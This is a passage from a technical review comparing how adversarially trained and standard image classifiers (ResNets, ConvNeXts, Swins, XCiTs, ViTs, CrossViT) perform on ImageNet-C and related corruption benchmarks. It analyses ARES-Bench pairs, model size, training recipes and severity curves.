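| Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Shot noise | 27.0 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 34.4 |
| Impulse noise | 23.8 | 12.4 | 29.6 | 24.8 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
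| Motion blur | 38.7 | 30.4 | 48.4 | 30.9 |
| Zoom blur | 36.2 | 31.4 | 40.5 | 32.0 |
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Frost | 38.1 | 25.6 | 43.9 | 40.4 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 45.2 | 45.4 | 51.1 | 47.2 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| JPEG compression | 53.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 |

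Fog and reduced contrast are by far the worst corruptions for the robust ResNets, which label about 5% of the foggy images correctly, compared with 18.1% for AlexNet. These two corruptions account for about half of the total gap in both pairs. Over the other 13 corruptions, the gap averages 6.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 5.4 points for the ResNet-152.

The frequency argument correctly predicted the losses in fog and contrast and the gains under pixelation. It wrongly predicted gains under defocus blur, where the robust models lose 17 and 23 points, and under motion and zoom blur, where they also lose accuracy. Under glass blur, the ResNet-50 gains 4 points and the ResNet-152 loses 1.

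Under both the geometric and the frequency argument, adversarial training should improve accuracy on noise, but the ResNet-50 loses 8 to 11 points. The ResNet-152 roughly matches its peer on Gaussian and shot noise, even though its clean accuracy is about 13 points lower. This could mean that adversarial training protects against noise but the drop in clean accuracy cancels the benefit. The compression of the ImageNet-C files may also hide some of the gain.

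The AlexNet results fit the predictions better. Universal adversarial training raised AlexNet's accuracy from 11.4% to 20.1% with Gaussian noise and from 28.2% to 42.3% with pixelation, and lowered it from 18.1% to 4.3% with fog.

Rusak and colleagues note a conflict with Kang and colleagues, who found in 2019 that adversarial training helps against elastic distortion and JPEG compression on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The conflict is weaker than it looks because Kang and colleagues optimized their distortions to fool the model, whereas ImageNet-C applies ordinary ones. Shafahi and colleagues' ResNet-50 is also slightly better than its peer on both elastic distortion and JPEG compression.

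### More models and a second radius

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including most of the robust ResNets available at the time. The paper focuses mainly on natural changes between datasets and on adjusting for clean accuracy, but it also reports each model's raw accuracy on corrupted images.

This average covers 20 corruptions, including greyscale, speckle noise and colour saturation, and counts 18 of them twice, once using the published JPEG files and once using corruptions computed in memory without compression. It is therefore not an ImageNet-C score, and the figures are comparable with each other but not with those of Rusak and colleagues.

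| Model | Clean accuracy | Average corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 4/255 (Robustness library) | 62.4% | 32.4% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 8/255 (Robustness library) | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 3 (Robustness library) | 57.9% | 31.8% |
| ResNet-50, Shafahi and colleagues | 60.5% | 29.4% |
| ResNet-152, standard | 78.3% | 47.8% |
| ResNet-152, Xie and colleagues, no denoising | 62.3% | 35.8% |
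| ResNet-152, Xie and colleagues, denoising | 65.3% | 38.0% |

Every robust model is again 9 to 18 points below its standard peer. The denoising ResNeXt-101 is also lower, averaging 40.9%, while the standard ResNeXt-101s in the collection average between 49.7% and 52.1%.

Doubling the training radius from 4/255 to 8/255 in the Robustness library's ResNet-50 nearly doubles the gap, from 9.2 to 17.7 points. The model trained at 8/255 is barely ahead of AlexNet, which averages 21.6%. The gap for any one released model therefore depends partly on the radius its creators chose.

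The ℓ2 model has 4.5 points less clean accuracy than the ℓ∞ model trained at 4/255, but almost the same corruption accuracy. This may mean that ℓ2 training transfers better to corruptions, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and their radii are not equivalent.

The denoising layers appear to help a little. The ResNet-152 with them scores 3.0 points higher on clean accuracy and 2.2 points higher on corruption accuracy than the one without, but the gap is still 9.8 points.

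The collection also includes ResNet-50s trained with Gaussian noise for randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Each noise level has one model trained on noise alone and another trained on noise plus one PGD step, so comparing the two comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training.

| Standard deviation of the training noise | Noise only | Noise and PGD |
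|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.7% | 37.2% |
| 0.50 | 39.8% | 35.7% |
| 1.00 | 34.9% | 29.8% |

Adversarial training lowers average corruption accuracy in every comparison, by 3.5 to 5.1 points. Clean accuracy falls by about twice as much or more, from 70.3% to 60.5% at the lowest noise level. The models come from two separate releases, so other training details may also differ, but the architecture and noise are the same.

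### The design of ARES-Bench

These early comparisons relied on whatever models were available, whereas ARES-Bench also includes the ones that Liu and colleagues adversarially trained themselves.

The benchmark tests its 55 models on ten sets of images without adversarial perturbations:

- ImageNet-like photographs: the original validation set, a newly collected replacement called ImageNet-V2, and the original images with corrected labels;
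- real images that differ from ImageNet: unusual backgrounds and viewpoints (ObjectNet), photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong (ImageNet-A), art and cartoons (ImageNet-R), and difficult viewing angles (ImageNet-V);
- artificial changes and sketches: ImageNet-C, Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the texture of each image, and ImageNet-Sketch.

Liu and colleagues measure robust accuracy by attacking each model at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 with a one-step attack, a 100-step PGD attack and AutoAttack. They use only 1,000 random validation images because the attacks take a lot of compute. Each robust accuracy therefore has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so small differences between models may be noise.

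They trained their own ResNets at 4/255 for 95 epochs (passes through the training set). Their augmentations included Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and RandAugment, which applies random transformations such as shearing and contrast changes.

### The ResNet scores

The corruption scores here are 1 − mCE, and the robust accuracies are from AutoAttack.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | 1 − mCE |
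|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 75.9% | – | 23.3 |
| | Liu and colleagues | 66.1% | 34.1% | 15.3 |
| | Salman and colleagues | 64.2% | 36.9% | 14.9 |
| | Robustness library | 62.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| ResNet-101 | Standard | 77.3% | – | 29.6 |
| | Liu and colleagues | 70.4% | 42.2% | 20.6 |
| ResNet-152 | Standard | 78.2% | – | 30.7 |
| | Liu and colleagues | 72.4% | 46.7% | 24.4 |
| | Feature denoising | 65.4% | 41.0% | 17.5 |
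| Wide-ResNet-50 | Standard | 81.5% | – | 40.4 |
| | Liu and colleagues | 70.1% | 39.3% | 18.5 |
| | Salman and colleagues | 68.8% | 41.7% | 19.5 |

The three robust ResNet-50s come from separate groups. Their robust accuracy ranges from 30.9% to 36.9%, but their corruption scores differ by only 0.4 points. The most robust model has the lowest corruption score, though the difference is too small to matter. For this architecture, higher robust accuracy did not improve performance on corrupted images.

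Robust accuracy and corruption scores rise together in larger networks. From the ResNet-50 to the ResNet-152, Liu and colleagues' own models gain 12.6 points of robust accuracy and 9.1 points of corruption score. But the standard models also gain 7.4 points of corruption score over the same range, so most of this improvement probably comes from network size. The gap in corruption score between the standard and robust models shows no clear trend with size. It is 8.0 points for the ResNet-50, 9.0 for the ResNet-101 and 6.3 for the ResNet-152.

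Model size can outweigh the effect of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues' robust ResNet-152 scores slightly higher than the standard ResNet-50 (24.4 against 23.3), even though its clean accuracy is lower. A reader who ignored the difference in size could wrongly conclude that adversarial training helps.

The feature-denoising ResNet-152 scores 6.9 points below Liu and colleagues' version. Its larger training radius is a likely reason, given the results for the Robustness library's models. The larger radius also explains why its robust accuracy is lower than that of Liu and colleagues' model at 4/255 but higher at 8/255. The architectures and training recipes differ too, so the radius may not be the whole explanation.

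Rusak and colleagues' accuracies, converted to 1 − mCE with AlexNet's errors from the same paper, give 18.1 for the feature-denoising model and 30.7 for the standard ResNet-152. The ARES-Bench figures are 17.5 and 30.7. Both groups found a gap of about 13 points, so a preprocessing error in one group's evaluation is unlikely to be the cause.

By the same conversion, Shafahi and colleagues' ResNet-50 scores 10.8, about 4 points below the three robust ResNet-50s in ARES-Bench. Part of the 10-point gap that Rusak and colleagues reported for this architecture was therefore specific to that one weak model.

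### Severity and other kinds of change

Liu and colleagues also plotted accuracy against corruption severity. The curves of the adversarially trained models flatten at high severities, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of resistance to severe corruption. They attribute this resistance to the models' greater reliance on shape, since severe corruption destroys texture. But a less accurate model also has less accuracy to lose, so a flatter curve is weak evidence of resistance. The results of Rusak and colleagues also suggest that shape does not help much in heavy fog.

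The other test sets support the idea better. Liu and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 is more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R (40.3% against 35.4%) and Stylized-ImageNet (13.2% against 7.4%), although its clean accuracy is almost 10 points lower. Both sets change the texture of objects while keeping much of their shape. On ObjectNet, where the viewpoint and background change, the robust model is about half as accurate as the standard one (9.1% against 17.9%). Adversarial training thus helps with some image changes, but ImageNet-C contains few corruptions of that kind.

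### The Wide-ResNet gap

The gap for the Wide-ResNet-50 is 21 to 22 points, more than twice as large as for most of the other ResNets, mainly because the standard model scores so high. Its clean accuracy is 81.5%, above that of the much deeper ResNet-152, and its corruption score is almost 10 points higher than the ResNet-152's.

Liu and colleagues do not describe how this model was trained, but a newer recipe is the likely explanation. Taori and colleagues tested an older standard Wide-ResNet-50-2 from torchvision, a library of pretrained models. Its clean accuracy is 78.5%, three points lower than that of the ARES-Bench version. The standard ResNet-50, by contrast, has nearly the same clean accuracy in both collections.

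The older Wide-ResNet gives a rough estimate of the gap with a more suitable peer. It averages 46.2% on Taori and colleagues' corruptions, almost the same as the standard ResNet-101 at 46.1%. The ResNet-101 scores 29.6 in ARES-Bench. If the Wide-ResNet scored about the same there, the gap would shrink to 10 or 11 points, close to that of the other ResNets. The estimate is rough because the two benchmarks weight corruptions differently.

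The newer recipe would then be worth about 11 points of corruption score by itself, as much as the estimated effect of adversarial training.

### The RobustBench entry

On Croce and colleagues' ImageNet-C leaderboard, the standard ResNet-50 is 3.4 points more accurate than Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained Wide-ResNet-50-2, which is a larger model. In Taori and colleagues' collection, the older standard Wide-ResNet-50-2 is 4.6 points more accurate on corrupted images than the standard ResNet-50. Adding the two differences roughly corrects for size and gives a gap of about 8 points between the standard and adversarially trained Wide-ResNet-50-2.

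Croce and colleagues added ImageNet-3DCC to the leaderboard partly to find out whether models had become too specialized to ImageNet-C. But the leaderboard has only this one ℓ∞-robust model and no comparable standard model, so it cannot show whether the two suites give similar results for adversarial training.

The mix of corruptions in ImageNet-3DCC gives some reason to expect a gap there too. Four of its 12 corruptions are forms of defocus or motion blur, which greatly lowered the accuracy of both of Rusak and colleagues' robust ResNets, and another is fog. But ImageNet-3DCC has no separate contrast corruption, and the one in ImageNet-C contributed more than a fifth of the gap in both pairs, so the size of the gap could be quite different.

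## Adversarially trained ConvNeXts and transformers against standard models

The robust ResNets are small or dated, and most have low robust accuracy. If low robust accuracy caused their corruption gap, newer networks should have a smaller gap. Most of the evidence on this still comes from ARES-Bench, which Liu and colleagues published in February 2023. It has ten pairs of adversarially trained and standard models in which the standard ConvNeXt, Swin, XCiT or ViT was trained only on ImageNet-1K, the usual ImageNet training set of about 1.28 million images. Standard models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K score higher still.

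### The paired scores

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained | 1 − mCE, standard | 1 − mCE, adversarially trained | Corruption gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 48M | 83.2% | 76.1% | 50.5 | 36.5 | 14.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84M | 83.8% | 77.1% | 53.2 | 38.8 | 14.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189M | 84.3% | 78.1% | 55.4 | 40.7 | 14.7 |
| Swin-S | 47M | 83.2% | 75.8% | 45.1 | 37.1 | 8.0 |
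| Swin-B | 84M | 83.4% | 76.8% | 45.6 | 39.3 | 6.3 |
| XCiT-S | 45M | 82.4% | 73.3% | 50.1 | 28.5 | 21.6 |
| XCiT-M | 80M | 82.6% | 74.1% | 50.5 | 30.2 | 20.3 |
| XCiT-L | 180M | 83.0% | 75.1% | 50.2 | 32.0 | 18.2 |
| ViT-S | 21M | 74.4% | 70.2% | 32.0 | 27.8 | 4.2 |
| ViT-B | 83M | 75.8% | 73.4% | 34.3 | 36.6 | −2.3 |

The standard model scores higher in nine of the ten pairs, all except ViT-B. Higher robust accuracy did not close the gap. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 has 34.1% robust accuracy and a gap of 8.0 points, while their ConvNeXt-L has 60.1% robust accuracy and a gap of 14.7 points.

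Adversarially trained models have improved a great deal in corruption accuracy, but standard models have improved too. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-S scores 36.5, compared with 30.7 for the standard ResNet-152, even though the ConvNeXt-S has two points lower clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained model in the benchmark, a Swin-L with 62.3% robust accuracy, has a corruption score of 43.4. The standard Swin-S scores 1.7 points higher with a quarter of the parameters. The table omits the Swin-L because it has no standard counterpart trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

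Robust accuracy also predicts corruption accuracy poorly across architectures. The adversarially trained XCiT-L and ViT-B have nearly the same robust accuracy (49.6% and 49.7%), but the ViT-B scores 4.6 points higher on corrupted images. Their gaps to their standard peers differ far more (18.2 and −2.3 points) because the peers themselves differ widely in corruption accuracy.

### The effect of model size

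The corruption score of the adversarially trained models rises with size in every family. Whether the gap between them and the standard models shrinks depends on how much the standard models gain with size.

ConvNeXt is the clearest case in which the corruption gap between adversarially trained and standard models does not shrink with size. From S to L, the adversarially trained model gains 4.2 points of corruption score, 2.0 points of clean accuracy and 5.8 points of robust accuracy. The clean-accuracy gap shrinks from 7.1 to 6.2 points, but the corruption gap grows from 14.0 to 14.7 because the standard ConvNeXt gains 4.9 points of corruption score. This increase is too small to call a trend, since there is only one adversarially trained model of each size and a second training run could easily move a score by a few tenths.

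In the XCiT series, the gap falls by 3.4 points from S to L because the adversarially trained models gain 3.5 points while the standard ones score almost the same at all three sizes. Adversarial training may need more capacity because the network has to fit a whole neighbourhood around each training image. Increasing size alone would still close the gap very slowly. The parameter count quadruples from XCiT-S to XCiT-L, and at the same rate, closing the remaining 18.2 points would take more than five further quadruplings, or roughly 300 billion parameters. This extrapolation is only a rough guide to the scale required.

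The XCiT pairs may also be mismatched in size. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for training and testing robust models, lists Debenedetti and colleagues' medium robust model as XCiT-M12 and describes it as similar in scale to Swin-S, which has 47 million parameters. ARES-Bench gives 80 million for XCiT-M, so the standard XCiT-M is probably much larger than the robust model beside it in the table. The size difference is unlikely to explain much of a 20-point gap, because size makes little difference among the standard XCiTs.

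Swin looks more promising. Its gap falls from 8.0 to 6.3 points as the parameter count less than doubles, because the adversarially trained model gains 2.2 points and the standard one only 0.5. If a standard Swin-L trained on ImageNet-1K gained another 0.5 points, it would lead the adversarially trained Swin-L by under 3 points, but this is a guess from two sizes. The comparison might also be unfair, because Liu and colleagues say ImageNet-21K weights made it practical to train larger models adversarially, so their Swin-L may have benefited from extra data.

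### Differences between the standard peers

Most of the variation in the gap comes from the standard models. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B and ViT-B all have about 84 million parameters, and their corruption scores are within 2.7 points of each other (38.8, 39.3 and 36.6). The scores of their standard counterparts span 18.9 points (53.2, 45.6 and 34.3).

One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues trained all three robust models in nearly the same way, for 300 epochs with the AdamW optimizer, RandAugment, Mixup, random erasing of image regions, and softened labels. They collected most of the standard models from other groups, whose recipes differ. The robust XCiTs also came from a separate group, and they score well below the other robust models of similar clean accuracy. The large XCiT gap could therefore reflect the training recipe as much as the architecture.

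The gap in corruption accuracy between standard and adversarially trained models is smaller for Swin than for ConvNeXt, mostly because the standard Swin is weaker on corrupted images. The standard ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S have the same clean accuracy, 83.2%, but ConvNeXt-S scores 5.4 points higher on corrupted images. The adversarially trained Swin scores 0.6 points higher than its ConvNeXt counterpart, which contributes slightly to the smaller gap.

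Other measurements confirm that standard Swins are weak on corrupted images. In *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2022) found an mCE of 54.92 for Swin-S and 54.45 for Swin-B, or 45.1 and 45.6 on 1 − mCE, exactly the ARES-Bench scores. They traced part of the weakness to Swin's non-overlapping image patches and to the lack of convolutions in its feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately. When they changed both in Swin-T, a smaller version, and retrained it, its mCE improved from 61.96 to 54.10, while its clean accuracy rose only from 81.2% to 82.0%.

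That 7.9-point improvement is about as large as the whole gap for Swin-S. A modified Swin might also do better after adversarial training, but no one seems to have tested this. Even so, a small gap doesn't show that an architecture suits adversarial training, since the standard version may just have an avoidable weakness.

The peer comparisons also complicate the argument that some of the losses come from a greater dependence on low frequencies. In Liu and colleagues' low-pass test, adversarial training lowered the average cutoff by 2.9 for XCiT-L, 4.8 for ConvNeXt-L, 6.5 for Swin-B and 7.2 for ViT-B. The corruption gaps for these models run in the opposite order, at 18.2, 14.7, 6.3 and −2.3 points respectively. If a shift towards low frequencies were the main cause of the gap, the models that shifted most should have the largest gaps. These results don't support the argument, though four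 models with such different peers are not enough to settle the question.

### The ViT exception

Liu and colleagues report that ViT is the only architecture that adversarial training does not make worse at handling natural changes to images. They base this on accuracy averaged over their ten test sets, where the adversarially trained ViT-S and ViT-B both beat their standard counterparts (35.2% against 34.0%, and 39.1% against 35.8%). On ImageNet-C alone, only the adversarially trained ViT-B beats its counterpart. Much of the average advantage comes from test sets of art, sketches and images with altered textures. On ImageNet-R, for example, the adversarially trained ViT-B is 50.7% accurate and the standard one 32.8%.

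They suggest that adversarial examples act as data augmentation and make up for ViT's weak inductive bias (the assumptions built into its design). A convolutional network is built to treat nearby pixels as related and to recognize a pattern wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn most of this from data. With only 1.28 million training images it can easily overfit, so any augmentation that makes memorization harder might help.

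The standard ViT-B in this comparison is weak. Its clean accuracy is 75.8%, about the same as that of a ResNet-50, which has less than a third as many parameters. The standard ViT-L is slightly worse, at 75.2%. Such results are common for plain ViTs trained without extra data. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) lists 76.7% for a ViT-B and 72.8% for a ViT-L trained on ImageNet-1K alone, and 81.4% and 82.9% for versions pretrained on ImageNet-21K. When a larger network does worse on the same data, the training method is probably the cause.

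Training can be improved without more images. ARES-Bench includes a ViT-B pretrained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image before it learns any labels. Tian and colleagues tested DeiT, which has the same architecture as ViT but is trained with heavy augmentation and regularization. Their Swin results match those in ARES-Bench, so their DeiT scores should also be comparable with the ARES-Bench scores.

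| Standard peer | Clean accuracy | 1 − mCE | Gap to the adversarially trained ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, plain training | 74.4% | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 45.4 | 17.6 |
| ViT-B, plain training | 75.8% | 34.3 | −2.3 |
| ViT-B, MAE | 83.6% | 49.4 | 12.8 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8% | 51.5 | 14.9 |

With either of the stronger peers, the exception disappears. The gap for ViT-B becomes 13 to 15 points, close to that of ConvNeXt-B.

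DeiT is also the fairer comparison, because Liu and colleagues trained their adversarial ViTs for 300 epochs with RandAugment and Mixup, much like DeiT's recipe. The low accuracy of the plain ViTs suggests that they were not trained with a comparable recipe. The adversarially trained ViT-B's 2.3-point lead may therefore come entirely from ordinary augmentation.

The augmentation explanation could still be partly right, since adversarial examples may help a ViT that has little other regularization. But DeiT's recipe raises the corruption score of a ViT-B by 17.2 points, while adversarial training combined with ordinary augmentation raises it by 2.3. For a ViT that already has good augmentation, adversarial training at 4/255 seems to hurt performance on ImageNet-C considerably.

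The adversarially trained ViT-B does well for a robust model, matching the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-S on corrupted images (36.6% and 36.5%) with 2.7 points less clean accuracy. But standard ViTs also do well on corrupted images. DeiT-B beats the standard Swin-B on them by 5.9 points, despite having 1.6 points less clean accuracy. The plain ViT design may therefore handle corruption well with or without adversarial training.

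### Accuracy by severity

All of these scores average over five severities, but Liu and colleagues' accuracy curves for adversarially trained models flatten towards the most severe corruptions. If the standard models keep losing accuracy there, adversarially trained models come closer to them under heavy corruption than under moderate corruption, which the average does not show.

The averages put some limits on this. Multiplying a model's mCE by AlexNet's average error of 78.9% gives a rough estimate of its error rate on corrupted images. For DeiT-S this gives an accuracy of 56.9%, and Tian and colleagues measured 57.2%. For Swin-T it gives 51.1%, and they measured 51.6%. The estimates are therefore good enough for a comparison with clean accuracy:

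| Model | Clean accuracy | Estimated accuracy on corrupted images | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, standard | 84.3% | 65% | 19 | 23% |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarially trained | 78.1% | 53% | 25 | 32% |
| Swin-B, standard | 83.4% | 57% | 26 | 32% |
| Swin-B, adversarially trained | 76.8% | 52% | 25 | 32% |
| XCiT-L, standard | 83.0% | 61% | 22 | 27% |
| XCiT-L, adversarially trained | 75.1% | 46% | 29 | 38% |
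| ViT-B, plain training | 75.8% | 48% | 28 | 36% |
| ViT-B, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 50% | 23 | 32% |

Averaged over the severities, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L and XCiT-L lose more accuracy than their standard peers. Their resistance to heavy corruption, if real, does not make up for what they lose at milder levels. For ConvNeXt-L, the accuracy gap is 6.2 points on clean images and about 11.6 points on corrupted ones. If the gap also narrows at the highest severities, it must be widest at the middle ones. For example, gaps of 9, 13, 15, 12 and 9 points at the five severities would average 11.6 points and follow this pattern.

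The adversarially trained Swin-B loses slightly fewer points than its peer, but it also starts with fewer. The last column adjusts for this. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure, the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, when each altered image cannot be matched with its original. By this measure the two Swins are equal. Only the ViT-B loses a clearly smaller share than its peer, and that peer is the poorly trained one. DeiT-B loses about 25%.

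A severity curve can also be flat because the model already gets nearly every image wrong, so more severe corruption cannot lower its accuracy much further. The robust ResNets that Rusak and colleagues tested were close to this point in fog, where their accuracy averaged about 5% over the five severities. Fog and contrast could therefore flatten a curve averaged across corruptions, even for a model that handles them badly. Separate curves for each corruption, unlike the combined ones, would show whether adversarially trained models hold up better under severe corruption or are just near their minimum accuracy.

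### The CrossViT results

ARES-Bench gives each model a single score across all 15 corruptions. Berrios and Deza (2022) report results by corruption for an adversarially trained transformer in *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer*. They tested ImageNet-C as a side experiment while studying how closely networks resemble the primate visual system. Their network, CrossViT-18, processes the image in two streams with different patch sizes and exchanges information between them.

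Berrios and Deza fine-tuned a standard CrossViT for five epochs in three ways: with adversarial examples, with images rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, and with both. They computed each adversarial example in a single step, using a radius of 2/255, half the usual one.

The model fine-tuned with adversarial examples alone did much worse than the original on ImageNet-C, with an mCE of 88.8 compared with 51.0, and its clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 64.6%. This is a poor test of adversarial training because the training failed. The model learned to resist only the particular attack used in training, which is a known risk with one-step methods. At a radius of 2/255, it is 59.9% accurate against a one-step attack but only 4.2% accurate against ten steps of PGD.

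The model trained with both rotation and adversarial examples is robust, with 54.3% accuracy against the same ten-step attack. It is best compared with the model trained with rotation alone, since both went through similar fine-tuning. The figures below are corruption errors as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better.

| Corruption | Original | Rotation | Rotation and adversarial training |
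|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 46.1 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Shot noise | 48.8 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Impulse noise | 46.4 | 75.0 | 83.2 |
| Defocus blur | 61.2 | 75.7 | 90.2 |
| Glass blur | 72.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Motion blur | 54.4 | 72.3 | 82.4 |
| Zoom blur | 65.0 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| Snow | 44.9 | 68.8 | 77.6 |
| Frost | 42.1 | 70.9 | 74.0 |
| Fog | 37.2 | 64.3 | 107.9 |
| Brightness | 41.5 | 54.7 | 65.0 |
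| Contrast | 37.0 | 67.6 | 100.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 67.2 | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| Pixelation | 46.8 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| JPEG compression | 54.2 | 76.4 | 58.7 |
| **mCE** | 51.0 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
| **Clean accuracy** | 83.1% | 79.2% | 73.5% |

The robust network is 28.5 points worse than the original. Fine-tuning with rotation alone makes the original 22.1 points worse, so adversarial training accounts for only about 6.4 points of the drop. The control is imperfect because Berrios and Deza also turned a quarter of the training images grey for the robust network, their best model, which combined rotation and adversarial training. Even so, comparing only the original and robust networks would overestimate the harm from adversarial training more than fourfold.

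Fog and contrast account for 5.1 of the 6.4 points. On both, the robust CrossViT makes more errors than AlexNet. Taori and colleagues noted in 2020 that PGD-trained models lose robustness to low-frequency corruptions such as contrast.

Adversarial training improved the transformer's results on four corruptions: glass blur, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. The robust ResNet-50 in Rusak and colleagues' comparison beat its standard peer on exactly the same four. That ResNet-50 is a small convolutional network from 2019, while the transformer was trained with a different method and half the perturbation radius. The agreement between such different models suggests that adversarial training itself causes the pattern and that architecture mainly affects the size of the effect.

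The noise results are again evidence against the geometric argument. Adversarial training raised the CrossViT's actual error rate by 4 to 8 points on the three noise corruptions and lowered its clean accuracy by 5.7 points. The model lost about as much accuracy on noisy images as on clean ones, so its larger distance to the decision boundary brought no apparent net gain.

If the ConvNeXts and Swins follow the same pattern, their lower scores would also come largely from fog and contrast, where they would do much worse than standard models. They would do modestly worse on most other corruptions.

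### Evaluations since 2023

No newer study appears to have repeated the paired comparison on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-3DCC, so the ARES-Bench pairs from February 2023 are still the main evidence in late 2026. Researchers have evaluated many robust models since, but for other purposes.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these evaluations, covering 706 robust models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its test images include the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, but its main measure is accuracy under attack on the corrupted images, which is much harder than classifying them without an attack. ConvNeXt and Swin score highest, mainly because they also have the highest accuracy under attack on uncorrupted images. ViT does best relative to the score predicted from that accuracy, which is consistent with its good corruption score in ARES-Bench. The architecture comparison includes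 only robust models, so it cannot measure the gap between them and standard models.

In *EasyRobust* (March 2025), Mao and colleagues adversarially trained their own Swins, ViTs and convolutional networks. Their Swin-B reaches 75.1% clean and 47.4% robust accuracy, and their ViT-B 70.6% and 43.0%. They report no ImageNet-C results for these models, although their toolkit can run the benchmark. They give ImageNet-C results only for a separate group of methods meant for natural changes. Researchers commonly test a model against either attacks or corruptions, depending on what they trained it for.

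In September 2025, Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models, including ConvNeXts, Swins and ViTs, on ImageNet-C. None of them is ℓp-robust. The study includes some adversarial fine-tuning of ResNet-50s, but with geometric patterns laid over the image instead of small perturbations.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most recent paired comparison, covers only clean accuracy. It matches 30 robust ImageNet models from RobustBench with standard models of the same architecture. The robust models are 8.5 points less accurate on average, with differences ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. The average loss in the ten ARES-Bench pairs is smaller, at 6.6 points, partly because the standard ViTs are weak.

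Researchers were still studying Liu and colleagues' models in November 2026. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on the RobustBench ℓ∞ leaderboard as of February 2025. Seven were ConvNeXts and Swins from Liu and colleagues or models built on those. The study used their ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L and ViT-B as examples of high-performing robust classifiers.

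In 2022 Tian and colleagues measured ImageNet-3DCC accuracies of 59.6% for the standard Swin-S, 59.9% for Swin-B and 61.5% for DeiT-B. DeiT-B leads Swin-B by only 1.5 points, compared with nearly 6 points of 1 − mCE on ImageNet-C, so the choice of standard model for comparison might matter less on this benchmark. The comparison still lacks scores for the adversarially trained versions, although Liu and colleagues have made their models public.

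## Stronger training recipes and more pretraining data

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) reports that the top ImageNet model on RobustBench at the time was still Salman and colleagues' Wide-ResNet-50-2, with 38.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. By early 2024 the record was 71.0%. Newer architectures explain part of this rise, and changes to the training recipe, larger models and more data explain much of the rest. Researchers mostly chose these changes to improve accuracy under attack. Often only the finished models have ImageNet-C scores, so it is hard to tell how much any single change affected corruption accuracy.

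### Light and heavy augmentation

The usual recipe for standard training of transformers uses heavy augmentation: Mixup, RandAugment, random erasing, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this recipe works badly for adversarial training. Their recipe keeps only random crops, flips and colour changes. It also raises the perturbation radius gradually over the first ten epochs and uses ten times the usual weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They added the changes one at a time to XCiT-S12, the smallest of the three robust XCiTs in ARES-Bench.

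| Recipe (each row adds to the one above) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.7% | 28.7% |
| Gradual increase in radius | 72.0% | 29.4% |
| Light augmentation | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Larger weight decay | 72.3% | 41.8% |

Robust accuracy rises by 13.1 points and clean accuracy by only 0.7. Debenedetti and colleagues think adversarial training already uses so much of the network's capacity that also fitting heavily altered images does more harm than good.

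Standard training works better with heavy augmentation. The light recipe lowers the clean accuracy of a standard XCiT-S12 from 80.5% to 79.0%, and that of a standard ConvNeXt-T, a small ConvNeXt, from 79.9% to 77.7%. A robust XCiT and the standard model it is usually compared with therefore differ in augmentation as well as in adversarial training. The difference in augmentation could explain part of the corruption gap of 18 to 22 points in the XCiT pairs, because heavy augmentation seems to help standard transformers a great deal on corrupted images.

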